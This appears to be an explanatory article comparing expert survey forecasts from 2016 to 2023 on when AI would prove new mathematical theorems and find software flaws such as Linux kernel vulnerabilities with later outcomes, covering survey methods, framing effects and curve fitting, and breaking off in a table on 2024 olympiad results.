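# How expert forecasts of the 2010s about AI in mathematics and computer security compared with what happened

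## What did the surveys ask, and how should their answers be read?

In May and June 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered a questionnaire about when AI would be able to do specific tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. One task was to prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The median answer was that AI had an even chance of doing this within 50 years, by around 2066. By December 2026, AI systems had proved many new theorems, including answers to questions that had been open for decades.

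The forecast is harder to compare with the outcome than those two facts suggest. The figure of 50 years comes from only 16 people. Another 15 answered the same question in a different form, and the published forecast, which combines the two groups, is 43 years. An even chance by 2066 also allows for an earlier date, so early arrival alone does not show that the forecasters were wrong.

### The 2016 survey

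AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is the fullest record of the questions. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They invited researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted responded, about 21%.

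A low response rate can bias a survey if people with strong views on AI are more likely to reply. To limit this, Grace and colleagues offered payment, kept the survey to about 12 minutes and left its subject out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not replied, and judged the differences small. Respondents were somewhat more junior (8.6 years in the field on average, against 11.1), but seniority did not predict when people expected machines to outperform humans, so this probably had little effect on the forecasts. A bigger limitation is that the respondents were experts in machine learning who were not selected for knowing how mathematicians find proofs or how security researchers find flaws.

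The list had 32 tasks, or milestones, and each person saw a random four. If all 352 respondents had answered every question they saw, each task would have had 44 answers on average (352 × 4 / 32). Half the respondents got each of two versions of the questions, which leaves about 22 answers per task and version. The actual numbers varied by chance and because some answers were missing. Grace and colleagues had between 24 and 52 answers per task, and 31 for the theorems. The split of those 31 into 16 and 15 comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which later tabulated the same data by version. A median of 16 answers is imprecise. If four of the late answers had been early ones, the median would have been about 20 years instead of 50.

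Respondents estimated when each milestone would become *feasible*. AI Impacts defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

Feasibility in this sense is hard to observe, because the definition gives no way to tell whether a task that no program has done is infeasible or has only lacked effort. The respondents expected AI to beat the best humans at new levels of the video game Angry Birds sooner than almost anything else on the list, but no program had done it when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022. The task may have been harder than it looked, as the organisers of the Angry Birds contest suspected, or it may have been feasible all along but no large lab had put in the effort. Most winners of the contest came from universities with modest computing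 budgets.

When a system performs a task in public, the task must have been feasible by then, and it may have been feasible months earlier. Measuring a forecast that was too late against the date of the public result therefore makes it look slightly more accurate than it was.

### The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023

Three later surveys put many of the same milestones to similar people.

| Survey | Whom the researchers contacted | Responses | What they asked about each milestone | Years in the fixed-years version |
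|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 (21%) | When it is feasible | 10, 20, 50 |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 524 (20%), of which 296 gave usable forecasts | When someone has achieved it and made it public | 1, 5, 10 |
| 2022 | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 (17%) | When it is feasible | 10, 20, 50 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues, 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | When it is feasible | 10, 20, 50 |

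Unlike the other surveys, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues asked when milestones would be "achieved and made public" rather than "feasible", so that outsiders could check them. This makes each milestone harder to reach, because a lab must also choose to pursue it and publish the result. If the 2019 survey gives an earlier date for a milestone than the 2016 survey, researchers had become more optimistic. A later date is weak evidence of greater pessimism, because respondents may just have been allowing time for a lab to take up the work.

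They also changed the list of milestones, keeping 18 from 2016 and adding a few, including two on computer security. Each person saw three milestones, and each milestone received 36.5 forecasts on average. A technical error left some questions out for part of the sample, so some answers date from March 2020 instead of autumn 2019. Separately, the team wrote again to all 352 people from the 2016 survey, but only 49 gave answers that could be matched and used, too few to say much about how individuals changed their minds.

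As the last column of the table shows, a 2019 respondent with the fixed-years version gave probabilities only for one, five and ten years ahead. If that person gave a milestone a 12% chance within ten years, any date for a 50% chance comes from the curve that the analysts fitted to the answers.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* returned to the 2016 wording almost unchanged, and warned that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with it. Its questionnaire said to expect about 15 minutes of questions and asked for "current best guesses", which is a fair description of what all four surveys collected. In 2023 the same group widened the sample to six venues. The resulting paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered 39 tasks with about 250 estimates for each, so small samples are much less of a problem there.

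### Two ways to ask the same question

The two versions of the questions differ only in what the respondent fills in. In the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give the number of years until the event becomes that likely. In the *fixed-years framing*, they see three dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and give the probability that the event will have happened by each. Respondents with settled beliefs would describe the same curve of probability over time in both framings.

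Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was framed. The clearest example is a 2016 question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked to name the year by which this had a 50% chance of happening gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability that it would happen within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The two results can be compared directly because a typing error made this question offer 40 years where the others offered 50. Respondents were assigned to the two versions at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is an unlikely explanation. According to AI Impacts, asking for the probability within a fixed number of years also produced later forecasts for most of the individual tasks. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more.

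The difference between the two framings also appeared in the much larger 2023 survey, so small samples don't explain it. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for the same question was 17 years away under fixed probabilities and 34 years away under fixed years. In 2016 the researchers had no clear guidance on which framing is more accurate, and they averaged the two.

The well-known figure of 50 years for the theorem question comes from the fixed-probabilities framing, which tends to give earlier dates, so it is not the most pessimistic number available.

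### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, and the analysts want a probability for every year. They get it by fitting a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the event has happened within $t$ years, and $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The shape $k$ controls how long the curve stays flat before it rises, and the scale $\theta$ stretches it along the time axis. For each person, a computer finds the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

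A respondent who gave the median answers to the 2016 question about machines that outperform humans at every task would put the chance at 10% within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. With $k=2$ the formula reduces to $1-(1+t/\theta)e^{-t/\theta}$, and $\theta=25$ years fits these answers well, giving 12% at 15 years, 48% at 40 and 91% at 100.

The two surveys used different methods to combine dozens of such curves into one *aggregate forecast*. In 2016, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the individual curves gave for each future year. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues took the median of all the shapes and, separately, the median of all the scales, and drew a single curve with those two values. They preferred this method because earlier research had found it more accurate and because a few extreme respondents affect it less. However, it can combine one person's shape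 with another person's scale and produce a curve that matches nobody's forecast.

Suppose three people all have curves with shape 2, and scales of 10, 25 and 100 years. Both methods put the 50% point at about 42 years. The 90% point is about 97 years with the median of parameters but about 245 with the mean of probabilities, because the curve with the 100-year scale lowers the average probability for centuries. The averaged curve is flatter and shows the disagreement between people as extra uncertainty.

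In real surveys, even the 50% date can depend on how the answers are combined. One 2016 milestone was to outperform professional testers on all Atari games. From the same answers, Zhang and colleagues got a 50% date in 2025 when they averaged the probabilities and in late 2033 when they took median parameters. An error of a few years in such a forecast can therefore come entirely from the method of combining answers.

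Neither method can represent the view that an event may never happen, because a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually. In 2023, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.

Respondents also disagreed widely, so an aggregate forecast is not a consensus. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while the equivalent figure for those from North America was 74 years. Respondents seem not to have known how far apart they were, since more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher on this question, according to AI Impacts.

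### What a 50% year means

A "50% year" is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. News reports tend to restate it as "experts expect this in 2066", which is a different claim. On the example curve with shape 2 and scale 25, the 50% point is 42 years away, but the most likely single year is the 25th, with a probability of only about 1.5%. The curve also gives a 6% chance that the event happens within the first ten years.

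So if the event does come in year ten, the forecaster thought that timing improbable but did not rule it out. One such surprise is weak evidence of bad judgement, and several in the same direction are much stronger, though less so if one advance caused them all.

A better test is how much probability the forecasters gave to the event happening by the date it did. For the theorems, the survey asked 15 people directly for the probability by fixed years, and their median for the first ten years was 5%. The Brier score measures the error in such forecasts by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

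### Terms from security and proof

A kernel is the core of an operating system. The **Linux kernel** controls a computer's hardware, divides memory among programs and decides what each program or user may do. It runs on most of the world's servers and, as part of Android, most of its phones. It has tens of millions of lines of code, mostly in C, a language that leaves managing memory largely to the programmer.

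A **vulnerability** is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do something the system should forbid. Most bugs can't be used this way. A typical dangerous flaw in the kernel is the "use-after-free", in which the code releases a piece of memory but later uses it again. An attacker who fills that memory before it is reused can feed the kernel false data. Since the kernel enforces the permissions for everything else, such a flaw can let someone with an ordinary user account take control of the whole machine. Finding a flaw is separate work from building an attack on it (an exploit) or repairing it (a patch).

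A **fuzzer** looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. Google's syzkaller has found thousands of bugs in the Linux kernel this way, using random sequences of the requests that programs make to the kernel. This kind of fuzzing requires no understanding of what the code is for, so automatic bug-finding is much older than the AI systems that read source code and reason about it.

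A **proof assistant** is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Mathematicians working with AI use Lean most. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a small trusted program accepts the proof only if each line follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. Readers therefore don't need to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

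## When did experts expect AI to prove new theorems?

Two of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey were about mathematics. The first was to prove theorems good enough for "top mathematics journals today", and to do so "routinely and autonomously", "including generating the theorems to prove". The second was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition".

Taken literally, the theorem task is very demanding. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals, publishes a few dozen papers a year, and most professional mathematicians never appear in it. "Routinely" requires repeated success, and "autonomously" excludes systems that a mathematician guides to the proof. The system also has to come up with the theorems, which means judging which unproved statements are worth proving. "Today" sets the standard at its 2016 level, even if journals later become more selective.

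Short versions of the question usually leave out these conditions. Grace and colleagues called the task "Math Research" in their chart, which gave a later date for "AI researcher". AI Impacts warned against concluding from this that respondents thought AI research harder than mathematics, because "AI researcher" was an occupation, and an occupation should take longer to automate than a similar-sounding narrow task. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks the survey forecasts against events, restated the task as proving new theorems of similar difficulty to those in top journals. This version leaves out "routinely", "autonomously" and the need to find the theorems.

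The Putnam competition is a yearly mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Entrants have six hours to solve twelve problems, and in many years half of them score two points or fewer out of 120. The problems need ingenuity but little advanced theory, and the people who set them have solutions. In research, nobody knows beforehand whether a statement is true or whether they can prove it, so one would expect AI to do well in the Putnam before it proves new theorems.

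The 2016 survey did not ask when AI would solve long-open problems, a question AI Impacts first asked in 2023. The 50-year figure from 2016 therefore does not apply to famous conjectures. It was for proving a publishable theorem, which has to be new but need not settle a problem that mathematicians have worked on for decades.

### The answers in 2016

The table gives the median answers for both framings, with the aggregate forecast in the last column. For the Putnam, 18 people answered the fixed-probabilities question and 27 answered the fixed-years question.

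| Task | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Years to 50%, aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 10 | 50 | 90 | 5% | 20% | 40% | 43.4 |
| Putnam | 15 | 35 | 55 | 5% | 20% | 50% | 33.8 |

The figure of "30 to 50 years" comes from these answers, which put the 50% point 33.8, 35, 43.4 or 50 years away, depending on the task and how the answers are summarised. For the theorems, respondents who were asked for the probability after fixed numbers of years gave even later forecasts, with a median of only 40% after 50 years.

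The respondents thought that most of the tasks were fairly close and that mathematics was far off. Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. In the aggregate forecast, proving new theorems was the most distant task and the Putnam came second, just ahead of writing a best-selling novel (33 years). The fourth, beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, was 17.6 years away.

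Respondents did not clearly separate research from the contest, though. The median chances within 10 and 20 years were the same for both tasks, and people asked when each task would reach a fixed probability put a 10% chance of proving the theorems five years earlier than a 10% chance of success at the Putnam. Yet a system that could routinely produce papers for top journals would presumably also beat undergraduates at problems with known solutions. Few people answered each question, and the two groups were mostly different, so this may be chance. It may also mean that respondents had no detailed picture of what either task would take.

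The spread of individual answers, which Zhang and colleagues later tabulated, supports the same conclusion. Among the 16 people who gave years for the theorem task, the time until it had a 50% chance of being feasible ranged from 10 to 100 years. The quartiles imply that at least six of them wrote exactly 50, which looks more like a round number for "a long way off" than a calculation. For the Putnam, one person answered 5 years and another 1,000. The 15 people in the fixed-years group disagreed just as much. At least one was practically certain that the theorem task would be feasible within ten years, and at least one gave that practically no chance.

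### Why the aggregate forecast is earlier than the medians

A median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, but the aggregate forecast averages everyone's probabilities, so a few confident people can change it a lot. For the Putnam, the median chances within 10, 20 and 50 years were 5%, 20% and 50%, while the mean chances were 17%, 33% and 60%. Drawing a straight line between the last two means gives a 50% chance after about 39 years, compared with 50 years for the medians. Including the people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years lowers the combined figure to 33.8 years.

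The theorem figure is more surprising, because 43.4 years is earlier than the 50% point in either set of medians. The fixed-years group can't be the reason, since its mean chance was only 46% even after 50 years. The average curve of the other group must therefore have passed 50% before year 43, although the median answer in that group was 50 years. This can happen because early answers can raise the average by much more than late answers lower it. Someone who puts the 50% point at 20 years may give a chance of about 90% by year 43, while someone who puts it at 50 years still gives about 40%.

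Zhang and colleagues combined the same 2016 answers using the median parameters of the fitted curves, and got 2056 for the theorems and 2059 for the Putnam. The 2016 paper's averaging method gives 2059 for the theorems and 2050 for the Putnam. The choice of method therefore changes which task the respondents seem to have expected first. Differences of less than about ten years in these data deserve little weight.

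### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues asked about both tasks again in 2019, describing them in the same words. Both forecast dates moved earlier, even though this survey asked when AI would publicly achieve each task, not just when it would be feasible. By their method, the theorem date moved by 11.9 years, from 2056 to 2044. The Putnam date moved by 29.3 years, from 2059 to 2030, the largest change for any task carried over from 2016.

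The gap between those two shifts depends on the method. Averaging probabilities, as in the 2016 paper, moves the theorem date by 18.0 years and the Putnam date by 18.5. Under both methods, each date moved by more than a decade. The Putnam change was statistically significant on a test based on the area between the two forecast curves, but not on one based on the largest gap between them. The theorem change was not significant on either test.

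Both surveys asked some respondents for the chance that AI would reach a milestone within ten years, and those answers can be compared without fitting curves. The median rose from 5% to 50% for the Putnam and from 5% to 12% for the theorems.

In 2016 the median chances for the Putnam were 5%, 20% and 50% within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 the median chances were the same, but within 1, 5 and 10 years. Perhaps some people spread similar probabilities over whatever dates are on the form, which is a reason to be careful in comparing the two years' answers. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because people who had to supply the years themselves also became more optimistic. Their median time to a 50% chance fell from 35 years to 12.5 for the Putnam and from 50 years to 20 for the theorems.

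People held these views loosely. For example, one of the few respondents who took part in both surveys estimated in 2016 that AI would have a 50% chance of reaching the Putnam milestone within 200 years, and in 2019 changed that to 5 years.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey went back to asking about feasibility and closed in August, a few months before ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts left the dates for individual tasks out of its summary, but Alexander tabulated the medians. The median date for an even chance of success was 2037 for the theorems and 2027 for the Putnam. In six years, the expected wait fell from 50 years to 15 for the theorems and from 35 years to 5 for the Putnam.

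No other forecast on the list moved as much. According to Alexander, the typical forecast date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, while the date for proving theorems moved 29 years earlier and the date for the Putnam 24 years earlier. The forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved only from 2061 to 2060, according to a later calculation by Grace and colleagues. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about mathematics rather than about AI as a whole.

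In 2023 the aggregate forecast for the theorems was 22 years, or about 2045. Grace and colleagues listed six tasks as more than ten years away. The Putnam was not among them, so its 50% date was 2033 or earlier.

That year's survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), also included the first question on famous open problems. It asked when an AI system given "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" could "solve one without more input from humans", with the Millennium Prize problems as an example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and six were still open in 2023. The aggregate forecast was 27 years, or about 2050.

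Respondents put a Millennium problem only five years further off than ordinary research papers, perhaps because the new question is easier in some ways. One success is enough, and people have already chosen the problems. The question is also vague, since "long-standing unsolved problems" covers everything from the Riemann hypothesis to old questions that few people have tried to answer. A respondent thinking of the easier ones could reasonably give an earlier date.

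The next table shows forecasts for the two original tasks in each of the four surveys. The median answers come from respondents who were given fixed probabilities. The aggregate forecasts all use the 2016 paper's averaging method.

| Survey | Theorems, median answer | Theorems, aggregate | Putnam, median answer | Putnam, aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2066 | 2059 | 2051 | 2050 |
| 2019 | 2039 | 2041 | 2032 | 2031 |
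| 2022 | 2037 | – | 2027 | – |
| 2023 | – | 2045 | – | 2033 or earlier |

The 2022 figure of 2037 is a median and the 2023 figure of 2045 is an aggregate, so the later date doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic. The aggregate forecasts put the theorem task about 22 years away in both 2019 and 2023, even though large language models had improved greatly in between and the 2023 question was only about feasibility.

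Alexander suggests that this may happen because respondents often choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, without working out a date, so the predicted date moves later as time passes. This fits the theorem aggregates after 2019, but not the period from 2016 to 2022, when the median number of years predicted for both mathematics tasks fell by more than two thirds. The differences between the 2019 survey and the others also make a four-year comparison rather unreliable, so the evidence for his view is weak.

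### What individuals predicted before 2020

None of these surveys sampled mathematicians. A few mathematicians had published their own predictions, some of them bolder than the typical machine learning researcher's.

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, predicted in his essay *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000) that computers would overtake human mathematicians at proving theorems during the twenty-first century. He expected them to be useful assistants before then, and illustrated this with an invented conversation between a mathematician and a computer. His forecast covers any date up to about 2100, so it is compatible with nearly every median in the surveys.

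Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has long argued that computers will take over most of mathematics, and he lists his own computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. In *Theorems for a Price* (1993) he imagined a paper from around 2100 that shows a famous conjecture to be true with very high probability and estimates what a complete proof would cost. In that future, full proofs are still expensive, and mathematicians do without some of them. In 2013 he gave a much shorter timeline, telling *Quanta Magazine* that computers would easily do most of what human mathematicians do within 20 or 30 years, or between 2033 and 2043.

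Christian Szegedy, who worked on machine learning for theorem proving at Google, gave the shortest estimate. According to a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, he predicted in 2019 that within a decade a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems.

Also in 2019, Daniel Selsam, Leonardo de Moura (the creator of Lean), Kevin Buzzard and several colleagues announced the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. The AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a proof that Lean could check. It would have the same time as the human contestants and get no credit for partial solutions. The organisers set no date, so the challenge is not a forecast, but it does show that people who knew the field well regarded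 a school-level contest as a worthy long-term goal.

These predictions concern different achievements, and people who publish such views tend to have strong ones, so the predictions are weak evidence of what most mathematicians believed. The predicted dates for AI that matches or replaces human mathematicians ranged widely, from 2029 (Szegedy) to some time before 2100 (Gowers). Survey answers varied even more. In 2019, respondents who gave years for the theorem task put a 50% chance of success anywhere from 8 to 200 years away, and one put a 90% chance 60,000 years away.

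Szegedy was less of an outlier in this group than the medians suggest. At least a quarter of its 20 members gave AI a 50% or better chance of doing the theorem task within ten years.

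## Did experts forecast when AI would find flaws in the Linux kernel?

The main surveys of AI researchers in the 2010s did not include such a forecast. None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey concerned computer security, and the estimates of 30 to 50 years were for its two mathematics questions. The closest forecast came in 2019, when machine learning researchers gave AI an even chance of finding a serious vulnerability in any widely used software by about 2025.

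### Where the 30 to 50 years could have come from

Long forecasts were rare in 2016. In the full results from AI Impacts, writing a bestselling novel was the only task outside mathematics with a median forecast of 30 years or more. The next longest median was 20 years, for translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document. The other 28 tasks each had a median of 10 years or less.

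Two of those 28 tasks involved computer programs. One was learning to sort lists of numbers much longer than any in the training data, for which the median forecast was 5 years. The other was writing short, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting, for which it was 10 years. These were the closest tasks in the 2016 survey to searching an operating system for flaws, though neither is much like it. Respondents were not pessimistic about either task.

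The respondents also estimated when four occupations would be automated, none of them in security. The occupations were truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The median estimates were 30 years for surgeons and 50 years for AI researchers.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), by Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee, reports another survey, of people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The questions were mostly about what share of all paid human tasks AI could automate. The median respondent saw an even chance of AI being able to do 90% of those tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. Those tasks include checking software for flaws, but the answers don't show when respondents expected AI to do it.

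The kernel claim may have arisen because people misremembered the mathematics forecasts as being about the kernel, but this is a guess. The fuzzer syzkaller was already finding kernel bugs by 2016, so a forecast of 30 to 50 years would have been strange that year unless it specified what kind of program had to find the flaws.

### The security milestones of 2019

Zhang and colleagues included two security milestones in the 2019 survey. The more relevant one required a serious vulnerability in widely used software to be "found primarily by a machine learning system reading the software's code". A fuzzer would not qualify because it doesn't read the code.

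The other milestone was for a fully autonomous system to beat the best human team in the Capture the Flag final at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In this contest, teams break into one another's programs to steal hidden data, called flags, while protecting their own. The human team could not make substantial use of AI tools.

The table gives the median answers, with the date of the aggregate forecast in the last column.

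| Milestone | Years to a 10% chance | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | 50% date, aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a serious vulnerability | 3 | 6 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 80% | About 2025 |
| Win the hacking final | 3 | 5 | 12.5 | 2% | 20% | 50% | About 2028 |

Only 12 people answered the vulnerability question in years and 15 gave probabilities, while for the hacking final 16 answered in years and 21 gave probabilities. But the method of combining the answers barely affected the aggregate dates for these two milestones. Averaging the probabilities and taking median parameters give 50% dates within a few months of each other, whereas for the theorem question in the same survey they differ by more than two years.

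Forecasts for the hacking final depended on how the question was asked. People who answered in years gave an even chance within five years, while those who answered in probabilities gave a 20% chance over the same period. For the vulnerability, the first group gave an even chance within six years and the second a 50% chance within five, but with so few answers, that near agreement could be luck.

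Individuals disagreed a great deal. At least one person gave zero years as the time until the vulnerability milestone was 90% likely, so presumably thought it had already happened or was about to. At least one person in the other group gave it no chance within ten years. The longest times anyone gave for a 50% chance were 30 years for the vulnerability milestone and 50 years for the hacking final, but the medians were far lower.

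The researchers' aggregate date for the vulnerability was 17 to 19 years earlier than their date for the theorems in research mathematics, depending on the method. It was also among the earliest for any milestone in the 2019 survey, close to the dates for reading text aloud like a voice actor and transcribing speech in a noisy room.

More surprisingly, the forecast date for finding a flaw in the Linux kernel was about three years earlier than the date for writing simple Python code, even though finding a serious flaw in real software sounds much harder than writing a sorting program. The forecasts came from small and mostly different groups, which may fully explain the gap. But the vulnerability milestone also requires only one success, so a system could reach it despite raising a thousand false alarms. A system would have to write good code much more consistently to count as able to program.

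That example also shows a difficulty in judging the milestone. Zhang and colleagues chose the new milestones partly because they seemed easy to check, but "primarily" leaves room for argument. If a system marks 200 suspicious functions and a human expert works out that one of them is dangerous, people could reasonably disagree about who found the flaw. "Serious" and "widely used" also require judgement, though the Linux kernel is clearly widely used.

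A serious kernel flaw found by a system reading the code would meet the 2019 milestone, but so would a flaw in a web browser or a popular image library. Since the kernel is itself widely used, the chance of finding such a flaw in it by a given date can't be higher than the chance of finding one in at least one widely used program. A group with consistent beliefs would therefore have put the 50% date for the kernel at 2025 or later. The survey doesn't show how much later, and it would be wrong to report 2025 as the date experts gave for the kernel.

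### The 2023 question about finding and fixing

By 2023, chatbots could follow written instructions, and Grace and colleagues added seven tasks to the 32 from 2016. Most of the new tasks were jobs that a person might give a chatbot. The security task was to find and patch a flaw in an open source project with more than 100,000 users, given a one-sentence description of the task and no other human input. This was the first security question in the Grace series, and it received about nine times as many answers as the vulnerability question of 2019.

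The aggregate forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do the task within ten years, by 2033. The forecast probably didn't reach 50% much earlier than that, because Grace and colleagues list the milestones in order of expected date in the published paper, and this task comes last among those expected within ten years, just after beating the best Go players with only as much practice as a human gets. Respondents expected AI to be able to win the Putnam competition sooner. They also expected it to be able to build a website that handles payments, from scratch and without help, by 2028.

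The forecast date moved from 2025 to the early 2030s between the two surveys, but the tasks are too different for this to show growing pessimism. The 2023 task includes repairing the flaw without breaking anything that the software's users rely on. It also rules out human help after the first sentence, whereas in 2019 the machine only had to do most of the finding. In other respects the 2023 task is easier, because the flaw need not be serious and the task only has to be feasible, not publicly demonstrated.

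The Linux kernel is an open source project with far more than 100,000 users, so finding and patching a kernel flaw would count as the 2023 task. Unlike the 2019 milestone, though, this task doesn't give an earliest date for AI finding kernel flaws, because a system might be good at finding them years before it can repair them unaided. Someone who expected AI to do the 2023 task in 2033 could consistently have expected it to find kernel flaws in 2026.

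### What security experts expected

All of these forecasts come from machine learning researchers. People in security had their own reasons to think about automation in the 2010s, mainly the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines attacked and defended software for several hours with no human help. Each machine received programs it had never seen, in compiled form, without the source code that people write and read. It had to find the flaws, prove they were real by attacking its rivals' copies, and patch its own copies while keeping them working.

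The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Like its main rivals, it combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, like $x$ in algebra, and collects the conditions the input must meet for the program to reach a particular line. Solving those conditions gives an input that reaches the line. A fuzzer might need billions of random tries to guess a particular eight-character password, while a solver can often work it out from the comparison in the program. But the number of possible paths grows very quickly with the size of the program. Ten independent yes-or-no branches give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion.

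DARPA kept the problem manageable by having the programs written for the contest and flaws planted in them, some of which imitated famous past flaws. The programs ran on a stripped-down operating system that offered them only seven kinds of request, while Linux offers several hundred. This design was sensible for a first contest, but success there revealed little about how soon machines could handle a full-sized kernel.

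Mayhem then entered the human Capture the Flag final at DEF CON, the contest used in the 2019 milestone, and finished last. Respondents in 2019 therefore forecast that a machine would go from last place to beating the best team in roughly twelve years.

Mike Walker, who ran the challenge for DARPA, called the result a proof of principle for defending software at machine speed. He expected it to bring closer the day when attackers lose their built-in advantage, but didn't say in what year that would happen.

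Among forecasts from groups that included security specialists, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors, came closest to setting a deadline. It covers AI techniques that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years. In one scenario, attackers use patterns in past vulnerabilities to find new ones faster and write code to exploit them. This implies that automated flaw-finding was something to prepare for by about 2023. But "plausible" is not a probability, and if nothing of the sort had happened by 2023, the authors could fairly have said they had only issued a warning.

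In his 2018 essay *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that going through code line by line is the kind of tedious work that suits computers, once they can learn what a vulnerability looks like. The tools of the time were not very good at it, but he expected them to improve and thought they might eventually become very good.

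Schneier also expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Both can use such a tool, but a software company can run it before release and fix what it finds. In the meantime, he expected attackers to have a great deal of old software to search, much of which nobody would ever patch. He described these consequences in detail but did not say when the tools would become good enough.

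The only short-term figure from the period is also the least useful. Cylance reported in *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017) that 62% of the people it polled at that year's Black Hat security conference thought attackers could well be using AI within the next 12 months. Cylance sold antivirus software based on machine learning, so it stood to gain if customers feared AI attacks. The question also covered any use of AI by attackers, so someone could answer yes while thinking only of more convincing phishing emails, which involve no software flaws. Finally, 62% is the share of respondents who agreed, not an estimate of the probability.

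### What can be scored

All four surveys gave dated probabilities for the same two mathematics questions, so we can measure how late those forecasts were. For security, we have two dated forecasts from the very end of the 2010s and one from 2023, each for a different task.

Most of what security experts wrote included no dates, so it can't be wrong about timing. Schneier's view of flaw-finding tools, for example, would have been equally correct whether they became very good in 2020 or in 2045. It is therefore not evidence that security experts either foresaw or underestimated the speed of progress.

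The best available comparison for the Linux kernel is the vulnerability milestone of 2019. If AI first found a serious kernel flaw by reading code in, say, 2025, that would be about when the median respondent expected the first such find in any widely used software, not decades earlier, as the misremembered version of the forecasts implies.

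## What has AI done in mathematics since?

When the 2016 survey began in May, computers could already settle a few open problems by brute force. That month, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a logic solver to show that anyone who colours the whole numbers red and blue must give all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple (such as 3, 4 and 5) the same colour. The proof filled 200 terabytes. But they had first turned the question into a finite search, and few research problems allow that.

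Programs that could attempt mathematics more generally were far weaker. In 2021 the best language models solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions, and Google's Minerva reached 50% in mid-2022. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that five years earlier all AI systems had struggled with simple word problems from primary school. The best-known research result of that period was a new link between two ways of describing knots, published in 2021. A DeepMind network helped mathematicians notice the link, and they then worked out the statement and proved it themselves.

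### Competitions

In 2024 and 2025, AI reached the level of the best human contestants, first at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and then at the Putnam.

| Contest | System | Score | Conditions | Who checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 of 42, silver | People translated the problems into formal language; some solutions took up to three days | Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, a former IMO gold medallist |
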